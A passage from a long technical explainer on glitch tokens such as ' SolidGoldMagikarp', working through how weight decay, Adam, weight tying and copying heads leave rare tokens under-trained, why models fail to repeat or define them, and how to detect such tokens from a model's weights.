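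This experiment supports the estimate for the tokenizer's corpus, but not necessarily for the text GPT-4o learned from, because OpenAI could have filtered out the spam after building the vocabulary. The paper's claim that the actress's name is about 2.6 times as frequent as 您好 ("hello") is also doubtful. The two token IDs are only 1.4% apart, which implies nearly equal counts. The paper's formula multiplies frequency by length, and her name has five characters while the greeting has two, so length would explain almost all of the claimed 2.6-fold difference.

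Zhang and colleagues suggest that these phrases appeared in the data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, but not in the later stages. Filtering before pre-training would also explain the failures, and the open-weight gpt-oss models offer some evidence. Their vocabulary is o200k plus chat-format markers, a total of 201,088 tokens according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the training text as mostly English, which looks like a large mismatch with a vocabulary that includes hundreds of Chinese spam phrases.

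Yet the phrases don't seem completely untrained. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* identifies about 936 tokens with embeddings so small that the tokens probably never occurred in training. These are reserved markers and a few single bytes. In a 2025 test of about fifty of the phrases, GPT-5, which uses the same vocabulary, translated some correctly in all four attempts and others in none, so the phrases probably differ widely in how often they appeared in its training text.

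## Working out what training does to the embedding of a rare token

Training changes a token's input embedding when the model reads that token, but it changes the output embedding at every prediction, because the model scores the whole vocabulary each time. A token that never occurs in the training text can therefore have an input embedding that contains no learned information, even though training has adjusted its output embedding at every step.

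### The input embedding

In each training step the model processes a batch of text, and the loss depends on the input embeddings only through the rows that the model looks up for that batch. If a token v occurs at several positions, the gradient for its row e_v is the sum of the gradients g_t that reach the vectors at those positions:

∂L/∂e_v = Σ g_t, over every position t that holds token v

If the token isn't in the batch, the sum has no terms and the gradient is exactly zero. In a model with untied embeddings, only weight decay can then change the row of a token that never occurs. The usual form of decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.99997, which sounds harmless. After 100,000 steps, however, it has compounded to

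(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 0.05

The row still points in its random starting direction, but it has shrunk to a twentieth of its starting length. After a million steps at the same rate, it would be about 10⁻¹³ of its starting length.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked this calculation against OLMoE, an open model trained on 5.1 trillion tokens. They found 251 input embeddings with lengths below one millionth. Of these, 250 had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², about what the training schedule predicts for a row that received no gradient. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text, but the sample was less than 0.01% of that text, so this doesn't prove that they never occurred. The narrow range of lengths is better evidence, because even one occurrence would have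 given a row its own gradient update.

In GPT-3, weight decay would have shrunk the row for a token that never appeared in training much less. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (OpenAI, 2020) gives a peak learning rate of 0.00006 for the largest version, a weight decay of 0.1, and 300 billion training tokens in batches of 3.2 million, which is about 94,000 steps. Even if the learning rate had stayed at its peak, the row would have kept 57% of its starting length. If GPT-3's embeddings were untied, the row would therefore still hold a scaled-down version of its random starting values rather than values near zero.

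Developers also apply decay in different ways, and this changes what happens to a token that never occurs:

| Weight decay on input embeddings | Models | Row of a token that never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Every row, at every step | OLMo v1.7, OLMoE | Shrinks towards zero |
| Only rows for tokens in the batch | GPT-NeoX, Pythia | Keeps its starting value |
| None | OLMo v1, OLMo 2 | Keeps its starting value |

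The difference between the first two rules also affects tokens that are merely rare. Suppose a token appears in 100 of 100,000 batches, with the learning rate and decay from the example above. If decay applies to every row, it shrinks the token's embedding at all 100,000 steps, including the 99,900 in which the model learns nothing about the token. If decay applies only to tokens in the batch, it shrinks the embedding at only 100 steps, by about 0.3% in total.

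Embeddings usually start with small values, so Land and Bartolo could still use short input embeddings as a sign of under-training in GPT-NeoX and Pythia. In OLMo v1 they had to use the output embeddings instead. They suspect that the choice of decay rule affects how well models represent rare tokens, but they knew of no systematic tests of this in recent language models.

In related experiments from *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024), stronger weight decay significantly raised the loss on low-frequency tokens but left high-frequency tokens largely unaffected. The developers of OLMo 2 turned off weight decay on embeddings for a different reason. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), decay made the embeddings very small, which can cause large gradients in the early layers. A comparison run with decay had more training spikes, with a spike score of 0.16 compared with 0.092 without it.

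More training on text that contains the token would normally fix a near-zero row. Liu and colleagues found an exception in models such as Mamba, which replace some or all attention layers with gated recurrences. In these models, a single token with a near-zero row can make the gradient for its embedding more than 30 orders of magnitude larger than normal. Standard training software squares the gradients to measure their total size, and the square of such a large number overflows to infinity. The software then divides every gradient by infinity, which gives zero. When the researchers continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, about 20% of the steps lost their updates this way, and the near-zero rows stayed frozen. Ordinary transformers avoid the problem if another token comes first, because attention brings in vectors of normal size from earlier positions.

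### The output embedding

For the output side, the derivation starts from the loss. If token t came next, then

L = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Let y_i be 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is then p_i − y_i. Since z_i = u_i · h, the gradient for the output embedding is

∂L/∂u_i = (p_i − y_i) h

Plain gradient descent subtracts η times this gradient from u_i. If token i is never the correct next token, y_i is always 0. Its probability p_i is always positive, so every step moves its output embedding u_i in the direction of −h.

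For example, take u = (0.1, 0.2), h = (1, 0.5), p = 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.5. The step subtracts 0.5 × 0.02 × h, which is (0.01, 0.005), so u becomes (0.09, 0.195). The token's logit for this h falls from 0.2 to 0.1875. If the token had been the right answer, p − y would have been −0.98, and the step would have moved u to (0.59, 0.445) and raised the logit to 0.8125. That upward step is 49 times as large as the downward one. An ordinary token receives many small downward steps and a few large upward ones, while an unused token receives only the downward ones.

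Over many steps, these pushes add up to

u_i(final) = u_i(start) − η Σ p_i h

where the sum runs over all the predictions. The hidden state h differs from one prediction to the next, so parts of it cancel in the sum, but its average does not. As long as unused tokens have similar probabilities, they all subtract roughly the same vector, and they drift together away from the average hidden state. Land and Bartolo suggest that this helps the model. If h contains a constant component that points against the shared direction, all these tokens reliably get very negative logits. They call this a working hypothesis, although it was good enough to help them find under-trained tokens.

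A token's input and output embeddings can therefore end up in very different states. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 tokens that had near-zero input embeddings but that a tokenizer can still produce from text. For 92% of them, the output embedding was at least 0.3 times as long as the vocabulary's median.

### How the optimizer changes the result

The derivation above uses plain gradient descent, but developers mostly train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's updates. The rescaling makes a large difference for rare tokens.

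One sign of the difference is that a model's embeddings tend to move away from the origin in a common direction, as Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) showed in *Too Much in Common*. They explained this as a "common enemy effect", in which every token except the right one moves against h at each prediction. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that this explanation is incomplete because the pushes have different sizes. In the three-token example from the first section, if the first token is the right answer, the values of p − y are −0.2946, 0.2595 and 0.0351. These values always add up to zero, because the probabilities and the y values each add up to one. Under plain gradient descent, the average of all the output embeddings therefore cannot move. While rare tokens drift one way, the other tokens balance them by moving the opposite way.

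Adam breaks this balance. For each weight, it keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, then divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight that usually has tiny gradients therefore takes larger steps than its gradients alone would produce. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the average of the squares and found it roughly proportional to the token's frequency. By that rule, a token 100 times rarer than another has an effective learning rate ten times as high. Adam amplifies the downward pushes on rare tokens more than the upward pushes on common ones, so the average embedding shifts.

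To test this explanation, they built a variant called Coupled Adam, which uses a single average of the squared gradients for the whole vocabulary. In models with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the average embedding vector was 82% as long as a typical embedding with standard Adam and 3% as long with Coupled Adam. This is strong evidence that Adam causes most of the shift in these models. In larger models, some shift remained with Coupled Adam, and the average vector reached 14% of the typical length. The researchers suspect that tied embeddings cause the remaining shift but did not test this.

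A shift shared by every output embedding doesn't change the predictions, at least in an untied model without weight decay. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, distinguishes this shift from a second effect that does change them. Under plain gradient descent, the downward push on an unused token is proportional to its probability, so the push fades as the token becomes less likely. In the worked example above, if h and the other logits stayed fixed, the token's logit would fall by about 2.6 in the first 1,000 steps but by only about 7 in total after 100,000.

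Kar compares this with sign descent, a simpler relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. At a learning rate of 0.0003, each step in the same example would lower the logit by 0.00045, however unlikely the token had already become, so after 100,000 steps it would have fallen by 45. The example exaggerates the effect because real hidden states vary, but Kar proves the linear fall exactly for a simplified model that learns one number per token instead of a vector. Part of the fall is a shift shared with other tokens, which has no effect on the probabilities.

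Adam also treats tokens unfairly when they are rare but not absent. When such a token is the right answer, its large gradient raises the running average of the squares, so Adam divides the upward push by a large number. The average then decays until the token's next appearance, and Adam divides the small downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers. Kar works out where a token's probability p* settles, compared with its true frequency q, if it appears at regular intervals:

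p*/q = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), where κ = N(1 − β₂)

Here N is the number of steps between appearances, and β₂ sets how slowly the average of the squares decays. GPT-3 used β₂ = 0.95. A token that appeared about 4,700 times at regular intervals during GPT-3's training would have N = 20 and κ = 1, so it would settle at 77% of its true frequency. With about 470 appearances, κ would be 10 and the token would settle at 3%. A lower learning rate would not help, because it shrinks the upward and downward steps by the same proportion.

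These figures for GPT-3 are only illustrations. The formula describes RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of the gradients, and again covers one number per token. In Kar's simulations, adding that running average changed the result little. Random intervals made the bias considerably worse when κ was large, so the formula, which assumes regular spacing, probably understates the bias for the rarest tokens.

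Adam limits how much a single appearance of a token can change its input embedding. With GPT-3's settings, a token's first appearance moves each number in the embedding by about six times the learning rate in total, because Adam's running averages keep producing smaller updates for a while afterwards. At GPT-3's peak learning rate, that is about 0.00035. If the numbers start at around 0.02, a common choice, ten appearances that all pushed in the same direction would change them by less than a fifth. The embedding can therefore remain mostly random even after the model has read the token several times.

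### What tying changes

In a model with tied embeddings, the same vector receives both the input and output gradients. If a token never occurs in training, its input gradient is zero, but the output gradient updates the vector at every step to make the token less likely as an output. The vector the model would use for the token as input then depends only on its random starting value, weight decay and these updates, none of which carries information about what the token means.

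Tying does stop the vector from shrinking to near zero. Liu and colleagues looked for near-zero input embeddings in 291 open-weight model repositories, counting only tokens that the tokenizer can produce from text. They found such embeddings in 67 of the 190 untied models (35%) and in none of the 101 tied ones.

The length of a tied embedding is therefore a poor guide to how much training it has had. In the 125-million-parameter models from the Coupled Adam experiments, the correlation between a token's frequency and the length of its embedding was −0.66 with standard Adam, so rarer tokens tended to have longer embeddings. With Coupled Adam, the correlation was +0.77.

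The output role also dominates for ordinary tokens. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared a tied version of OLMo-1B with an untied one. After aligning the vectors, it found that the tied embeddings had an average similarity of 0.719 to the untied model's output embeddings and 0.525 to its input embeddings. The two OLMo versions used different training data, but a comparison between GPT-Neo and Pythia, both trained on the Pile, gave a similar result (0.637 and 0.507). The paper traced the bias to early training, when the output gradients are much larger than the input gradients. Scaling up the input gradients reduced the bias, which supports this explanation.

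In 2023, Nanda used the same asymmetry to explain the strange clusters that had led to the discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp". He argued that because GPT-2's embeddings are tied and the odd tokens almost never occur, their vectors get a strong signal from the output side and none from the input side. The clusters would then reflect how GPT-2 avoids predicting these tokens rather than how it processes them as input. This was why he warned about applying the clusters to GPT-3. He also suggested testing the explanation on an untied model with the same vocabulary. GPT-J is such a model.

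His description of the gradients is right, and the surveys of tied and untied models support it. His belief that GPT-3 is untied is more doubtful. OpenAI's paper describes GPT-3's architecture as the same as GPT-2's apart from a change to attention, and the parameter counts also suggest that the embeddings are tied. The smallest GPT-3 model has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and a stated total of 125 million parameters. The layers account for about 85 million, one table of token embeddings for 38.6 million and the position embeddings for 1.6 million, which adds up to about 125 million. A second token table would raise the total to about 164 million, so either OpenAI tied the embeddings or it left one table out of the count.

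Among newer models, tying depends largely on size. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 as untied. The Qwen3 family uses tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untied ones from 8 billion. Tying saves a larger share of the parameters in a small model.

### Distance from the centre of the embeddings

Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed that the anomalous tokens had the shortest embeddings, which would put them nearest the origin. That turned out to be wrong, so they proposed instead that the tokens were those nearest the centroid, the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Their own measurements show that this revised idea is true in only two of three models:

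| Model | Tied? | Average distance from centroid | Distance of an anomalous token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | Yes | 3.39 | 1.54 (" TheNitrome") |
| GPT2-xl | Yes | 1.84 | 3.32 (" TheNitrome") |
| GPT-J | No | 1.00 | 0.06 (" SolidGoldMagikarp") |

In GPT2-xl, " TheNitrome" is among the tokens farthest from the centroid, and the nearest are common words such as " It" and " That". The rule that anomalous tokens lie near the centroid has exceptions in GPT2-small too. "inventoryQuantity", a string from the page code of online shops, is among that model's farthest tokens, at a distance of 5.23. Tying doesn't explain the pattern, since anomalous tokens are near the centroid in the untied GPT-J but far from it in the tied GPT2-xl.

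More consistently, many anomalous tokens lie at almost the same distance from the centroid. In GPT2-small, the 21 nearest tokens are all at distances between 1.530 and 1.538. In GPT2-xl, the 20 farthest are all between 3.32 and 3.34. This would be expected if the output gradients had moved them together. In GPT-J, whose input embeddings receive no output gradient, the anomalous tokens may have kept small random starting values. Those would also lie at similar distances, because random vectors with 4,096 numbers have nearly equal lengths. Rumbelow and Watkins also suggested that different starting values might explain why results differ between models, but they didn't test it.

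Closeness to the centroid does explain how the researchers found the tokens. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two embeddings usually lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centroid, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the approximate distance between them. In GPT2-small, two average tokens are about √(3.39² + 3.39²) = 4.79 apart, but an average token is only about √(3.39² + 1.54²) = 3.72 from " TheNitrome". A token near the centroid is therefore unusually close to almost every other token, and to the centres of clusters it doesn't belong to. A commenter identified this as hubness, a known effect in high-dimensional data. By the same calculation, an average token in GPT2-xl is about 3.80 from " TheNitrome" but only 2.15 from " It", so searching that model for the tokens nearest to each cluster's centre would probably have found ordinary words.

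## Explaining why the model cannot repeat the token or say what it means

A model can fail to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" because under-training disrupts how it reads the token's input embedding, carries that information to the position where the answer starts, or scores the token as an output. Explanations of glitch tokens differ mainly over which of these stages fails.

Unlike a request to repeat the token, the question "What is a SolidGoldMagikarp?" can be answered well without using it. If the model confidently defines something else, the token's low score as an output cannot be the reason.

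### How a model copies a token

Suppose the prompt is "Please repeat back the string ' SolidGoldMagikarp' to me" and the model has started its answer with an opening quotation mark. The next token should be the one that followed the quotation mark in the prompt. Transformers can copy it with induction heads. A head is one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer, and an induction head is a pair of them. According to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), when a cue token reappears, the pair retrieves what followed it last time and predicts that again. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey that credits the discovery to Olsson and colleagues, describes this as completing a pattern that begins [A] [B] and later returns to [A]. Here A is the quotation mark and B is the glitch token.

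The first head of the pair records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of " SolidGoldMagikarp" holds a record of the quotation mark. The second head, in a later layer, operates at the quotation mark in the answer. It attends to a position with a matching record and copies the token at that position.

The attention head relies mostly on the quotation mark to find the token, so it can find the right position even if the token's embedding is useless. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) found something similar for ordinary names and other entities. The surrounding words helped by guiding attention to the entity, not by storing information about it. If that also holds for glitch tokens, the rest of the prompt can direct the model to the token but cannot make up for a poor embedding.

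Once the head has found the token, it multiplies the vector there by a learned matrix M and adds the result to the hidden state. If the head attends only to token t, and earlier layers have left its input embedding e_t roughly unchanged, the head adds this amount to the logit of each token i:

u_i · M e_t

The head favours the right answer if this amount is larger for t than for every other token.

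As a small example, suppose M rotates every vector a quarter-turn anticlockwise. The token "cat" has input embedding (1, 0), which M turns into (0, 1), and training has given "cat" the matching output embedding (0, 1). The token "dog" has input embedding (0, 1), which M turns into (−1, 0), also the output embedding of "dog". The head therefore copies both words correctly. Now add a glitch token with input embedding (0.3, 0.1) and output embedding (0, −0.5). M turns the input into (−0.1, 0.3), and the scores are 0.3 for "cat", 0.1 for "dog" and −0.15 for the glitch token. The head attended to the right token, but the model answers "cat" every time.

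An output embedding of (−0.5, 1.5) would have given the glitch token a score of 0.5 and produced a correct answer. Training aligns the two embeddings this way only if the model has to copy the token in the training text. Real heads also keep only part of the information in a vector. In GPT2-small, each head compresses a vector of 768 numbers to 64, which preserves only about 29% of the length of a typical random vector. Training can adapt common tokens to this bottleneck, but it has little opportunity to adapt rare ones.

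### Why practice on other tokens may not carry over

A model that can copy fifty thousand tokens may still fail to copy one more, even though all tokens share the same matrix M. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proves that training does not teach a simplified transformer with large embeddings to copy a symbol absent from the training data, even if the whole task is to output the single symbol in the input. The paper also reports that performance got worse as models grew.

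Their remedy adds one trainable number b to each head and replaces M with M + bI, where I is the identity matrix. The extra term passes on the token's embedding unchanged. In a model with tied embeddings, the same vector is used to score the token as an output, so copying works without training on that token.

The same paper shows, however, that when a task doesn't require outputting the symbol, a transformer trained on enough varied examples can learn to tell whether two symbols are the same, even for symbols that were not in those examples. An embedding can therefore be useful before the model has learned anything about the token's meaning, as long as it differs from the other embeddings.

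That condition often fails in tied models. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained 10-layer models on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?", with 100 tokens held out of the training data. The held-out tokens' embeddings collapsed to nearly the same vector, and when several of these tokens were used as variable names, the model could hardly distinguish the variables. According to their mathematical analysis, the output gradients move all the unused tokens in nearly the same way while weight decay shrinks the differences between them. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but they also saw the collapse with AdamW, a widely used version of Adam.

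A head that passed embeddings straight to the output did not solve the problem on its own when a question contained several unseen variables. The models also needed varied training data and embeddings that were frozen or periodically reset during training. These results are direct experimental evidence that both copying and collapsed embeddings matter. However, they come from small models and tokens that never appeared in training, whereas many glitch tokens appeared a few times.

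Lazić and colleagues also found strongly correlated embeddings among the 99 reserved, unused tokens in Google's Gemma 3 models. If the embeddings of GPT-3's glitch tokens were as strongly correlated, the input vectors for "EStreamFrame" and "SpaceEngineers" would have been almost alike. This could explain why davinci-instruct-beta answered "SpaceEngineers" when asked about "EStreamFrame". But the model could have written "SpaceEngineers" in shorter tokens, so the answer doesn't show that it gave the single token a high score.

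### A low score for the right token

Even if the copying heads copy the right token, the model may not output it. If unused tokens share very negative logits, as Land and Bartolo suggest, the heads have to overcome that deficit, which can be large. For example, Jamba's start-of-text marker has a probability of one in a hundred million, so its logit is about 18 below that of a token with a probability close to one.

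A model that assigns a low logit to the single token can still write the same string in shorter tokens, down to individual letters, but only if it has learned the token's spelling. It can learn that only from text that contains the token. The output embedding can therefore explain why the model doesn't produce the exact token, but not why it fails to spell the string with other tokens.

Some failures seem to occur almost entirely on the output side. Land and Bartolo mention models so strongly biased toward one language, such as English, that they consistently translate a token instead of repeating it. A model that translates a token correctly must have processed it well as input. GPT-5's Malayalam answer to an Abkhaz word may be a similar case.

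### Questions about meaning

To repeat a token, the model only needs an embedding that it can distinguish from others and match to the right output, but to define the token, it must have learned facts about it. In "What is a SolidGoldMagikarp?", attention carries the token's vector to later positions, where the layers use it to retrieve related information. If the vector carries no such information, the other words determine most of the answer. The model gives a definition after "What is" and describes a person after "Who is", so its answer can be fluent and have the right form but be unrelated to the token. ChatGPT treated "What is 龍喚士?" as an incomplete question, which also fits this explanation.

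In other cases the vector does influence the answer, because the layers respond to any direction they have learned to use, even if the vector points that way by accident. If the embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" produced a hidden state similar to that of "distribute", the model would repeat "distribute" and list its synonyms as related words, as text-davinci-003 did. Someone in the 2023 thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* asked for the cosine similarity between the two tokens, which measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction. Outsiders cannot calculate it without GPT-3's weights, and a low value wouldn't rule out the explanation, since the resemblance might not appear until after several layers.

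A few training examples can also give a token a narrow and misleading meaning. One person who tried the r/counting usernames in 2023 found that ChatGPT sometimes interpreted them as numbers, possibly because of the forum's posts.

### After the first wrong word

Once the model has written "distribute", the answer contains an ordinary, well-trained token where the string should be. When the model has to produce the string again, a copying head can attend to the glitch token in the user's request or to "distribute" in the answer, but only "distribute" gives it a clear vector to copy. The model is therefore likely to use "distribute" in the next sentence too, and if it gives a definition, it will probably define that word.

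This may also explain why the older OpenAI models could not distinguish the original strings from their own wrong copies. A model has to compare the two vectors to detect the difference. If the later layers already treat the glitch token as the wrong word, the comparison finds a match.

Transformers also contain heads that limit copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes how Wang and colleagues found some heads in GPT-2 Small that move names towards the output and others that suppress a repeated name. In "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", the model needs to suppress "Tom" and write "Anna". Such heads often help prevent endless repetition, according to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. A glitch token might start a loop if copying outweighed suppression, but this is speculation because these studies used ordinary text.

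### Different answers at temperature zero

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that many of the odd tokens reliably made the model's answers vary at temperature zero, and they suspected that rounding errors were the cause.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the order of the calculations can affect the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, for example because it is processing other users' requests at the same time. The logits then change slightly.

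For an ordinary repetition request, the right token's logit is usually so far above the others that these changes don't matter. If the copying heads provide no clear signal, several tokens may have nearly equal logits, and a difference of 0.001 can determine which ranks highest. The token chosen then affects everything after it. For instance, the two answers to " guiActiveUn" both begin "You are" and first differ at the third word.

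An uninformative embedding can still lead the model to favor one output clearly. In the quarter-turn example, "cat" scores well above the alternatives even though the model has learned nothing about the glitch token. This could also explain the stable answer "Deity" for " Dragonbound".

### The interior-point argument

The explanations so far assume that some hidden state would make the model choose the right token, but that the layers can't produce it. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) showed that for some arrangements of output embeddings, no such hidden state exists.

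Their theorem concerns the convex hull of the embeddings, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the embeddings at its corners. Take three tokens with output embeddings A = (2, 0), B = (−1, 2) and C = (−1, −2), and a glitch token inside the triangle:

g = 0.4A + 0.3B + 0.3C = (0.2, 0)

Without a bias term, each logit is a dot product with h, so the logit of g is the same weighted average of the other logits:

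z_g = 0.4z_A + 0.3z_B + 0.3z_C

An average cannot be larger than the largest of the numbers averaged, so for any h, at least one of A, B and C scores at least as high as g.

| Hidden state h | z_A | z_B | z_C | z_g | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | A |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | B |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 | 3 | −0.2 | C |
| (0.2, 0), equal to g | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | A |

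In the last row, a copying head copies the glitch token's embedding perfectly, but the model still outputs A. No hidden state can give g a probability above about 25%.

A bias term can change this. If g had a bias of 0.1 and the other tokens had none, g would have the highest logit at h = (0, 0). Demeter and colleagues correctly argue that a bias changes the limit on an interior token's probability only by a constant factor, but that factor can be enough to put the token first.

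To look for the effect, the researchers trained two kinds of small recurrent language model, an older design than the transformer. They found the highest probability each interior word reached anywhere in the training text, then averaged the 500 highest of these peaks. In one kind of model, with embeddings of 50 numbers, the average was 0.004%, compared with 44.3% for a similar group of non-interior words. With 200 numbers per embedding, the averages were 0.113% and 99.0%. In the other kind of model, the interior words' average rose much more, from 0.4% to 40.0%. Because the researchers identified interior words with an approximate method and set its threshold to include at least 1,000 words in each model, the experiment is a poor guide to how common such words are.

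The argument seems to suit glitch tokens, many of which lie near the centre of the embeddings in GPT2-small. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) tested the idea with an exact method in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. For each token, they searched for a hidden state h that would rank it first. The search starts with the token's own output embedding as h. If another token ranks first, the search reflects h across the boundary between the two tokens and tries again. For any token still unresolved after 2,500 steps, a slower algorithm either finds a suitable h or proves that none exists.

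None of the seven language models tested, including GPT-2, had a token that could never be the top prediction. The quick search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had such tokens, mostly rare fragments and noise. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used the same code on two more transformer language models and again found none.

The number of dimensions helps explain the result. In GPT2-small, " TheNitrome" is 1.54 from the centroid, while an average token is 3.39 away. If h points from the centroid towards " TheNitrome", only the part of another token's offset that lies along that line affects how the two tokens rank. For a random offset of length 3.39 in 768 dimensions, that part is typically about 3.39/√768, or 0.12. Even the largest of 50,000 would be only about 0.5, well below 1.54. Real embeddings aren't random, however,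 and the closest competitors are probably other glitch tokens, because they lie at almost the same distance from the centroid as " TheNitrome".

The interior-point argument therefore doesn't explain GPT-2's failures. But Grivas and colleagues point out that a token can still be very hard to produce. They searched over all hidden states h within wide limits, while a model can only use the ones its layers compute.

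### What the measurements show

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, recorded the internal activity of Llama-2-7b-chat when it was asked to repeat tokens. The model failed on 6,425 of its 32,000 tokens. Attention weights and the activity of the small network in each layer both differed between these glitch tokens and an equal number of normal ones. In the small networks, the values were widely scattered for glitch tokens but formed a compact cluster for normal tokens. The differences were greatest in layers 19 to 31, close to the output. Qwen-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct showed similar patterns.

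These differences are evidence that something goes wrong before the final dot product. If only the output embeddings were faulty, the layers of an untied model such as Llama 2 would process the prompt normally, and the failure would appear only at that last step. The differences don't show whether the cause is a poor input embedding or a failure in copying, because either would change what the later layers compute.

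The attention results are also hard to interpret. In the Qwen example, weights for normal tokens mostly lay between 0 and 0.2, while those for glitch tokens were concentrated between 0.8 and 1. A weight near 1 means that a head attended almost entirely to one position, but the histograms don't show which one. The head could have attended to the glitch token and copied it badly, or attended to another position.

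The choice of tokens is another problem. Land and Bartolo tested 639 candidate tokens in the base version of Llama 2 7B and confirmed only 20 as under-trained. Most of the 6,425 tokens in the later study must have failed for less extreme reasons, so the measurements may not apply well to tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp".

The same study's repair experiment is more informative. The researchers found some units that were active for nearly all normal tokens and others that were active for none. When the model processed a glitch token, they increased activity in the first group and reduced it in the second, in layers 19 to 28 for Llama 2. This repaired about half of the glitch tokens across five models. The adjustment used the same constants for every token in a model, so it could not have supplied the identity of the token to repeat. For the repaired tokens, that information must already have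 been present, which points to a fault in how the later layers used it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. When Tang and colleagues tested the method on ten models and also required correct spelling and character counts, it repaired only 25% of glitch tokens on average. A method that edits embedding weights repaired 58%, which suggests that the embeddings cause a large share of the failures. The average doesn't show whether the input or output embeddings mattered more.

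GPT2-xl did better than GPT-J in the repetition tests, but this is harder to use as evidence because it fits all of the explanations about equally well. One possible reason is that GPT2-xl ties its input and output embeddings, while GPT-J does not. If a copying head passes on an embedding of (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, a tied model scores the token by taking the dot product with the same vector, which gives 1. An untied model might have an unrelated output embedding such as (0.8, −0.6), which gives 0. But GPT2-small is also tied, and it hardly did better than GPT-J. Another possible reason is that GPT-J's training data may have been a worse match for the tokenizer.

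Replacing the glitch token with sub-tokens fixed 85% of cases on average in Tang and colleagues' tests. This doesn't show whether the failure comes from the input embedding, too little training in copying the token, or the output embedding, because the replacement changes all three. In the same paper, the replacement also reduced the model's loss on the next 32 tokens of ordinary text by 3.8%. That text was identical in both versions, so a low output score for the glitch token is unlikely to explain the improvement. The model must have been getting less useful information from the glitch token as input than from the sub-tokens.

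### Experiments that could identify the fault

GPT-J would be a good model for a direct test because its weights are public and its input and output embeddings are separate. The simplest experiment, which requires no change to the model, is to compare a glitch token's logit when the prompt is to repeat that token with its logit when the prompt is to repeat a different one. If the logit is higher in the first case by as much as it would be for an ordinary token, copying works but the glitch token's logit starts too low. If it is hardly higher, the signal isn't reaching the output embedding.

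Other tests would change one part at a time:

| Change to GPT-J | Result to look for | Fault it would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace only the input embedding with one fitted to act like the sub-tokens | Definitions become correct | Input embedding |
| Add the token's own output embedding to h where the answer begins | The token now ranks first | Copying, since the output embedding is usable |
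| Raise only the token's bias | The token appears when requested but not elsewhere | Output score too low |
| Block attention from the answer to the token | The same wrong word still appears | The rest of the prompt supplies the word |

The last test could use what *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* calls attention lobotomy, which sets chosen attention weights to zero after the softmax. A thorough test would also block indirect routes, because other positions in the prompt may already contain information from the token.

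GPT-2 would be less suitable for the first change in the table because it uses the same embeddings for input and output. Replacing a token's input embedding would also change its output score, so a successful repair would not show whether the problem had been on the input or the output side.

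## Finding and confirming the under-trained tokens in a model

Finding all the tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp" by prompting alone is slow, because a vocabulary can have over 200,000 entries and each needs at least one test. Land and Bartolo first rank the tokens using only the model's weights, then prompt the model with just the 2% that look most likely to be under-trained. They have published a tool that does this for models in the widely used Hugging Face format.

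### Tokens to set aside first

Some tokens have to come off the list because an automatic prompt can't test them properly. UTF-8 stores most Chinese characters as three bytes, and a byte-level tokenizer may have a token that covers only the first two. Such partial UTF-8 tokens aren't complete characters, so a program can't insert them into a prompt as text. Unreachable tokens, such as Cohere's emoji tokens, can't be tested this way either, because the tokenizer never produces them from text.

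Land and Bartolo also list special tokens separately. Developers add these markers by hand, for instance to show where a text begins, and usually put their names in angle or square brackets. Many are left untrained on purpose because they are reserved for later use. Jamba has 1,542 untrained special tokens. In other models, special tokens that should never have occurred in training appear to have occurred anyway, probably because code repositories and guides to language models mention their names in ordinary text.

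### Ranking the remaining tokens

For a model with untied embeddings, the indicator is the length, or norm, of the input embedding:

‖e_i‖ = √(e_i1² + e_i2² + ... + e_id²)

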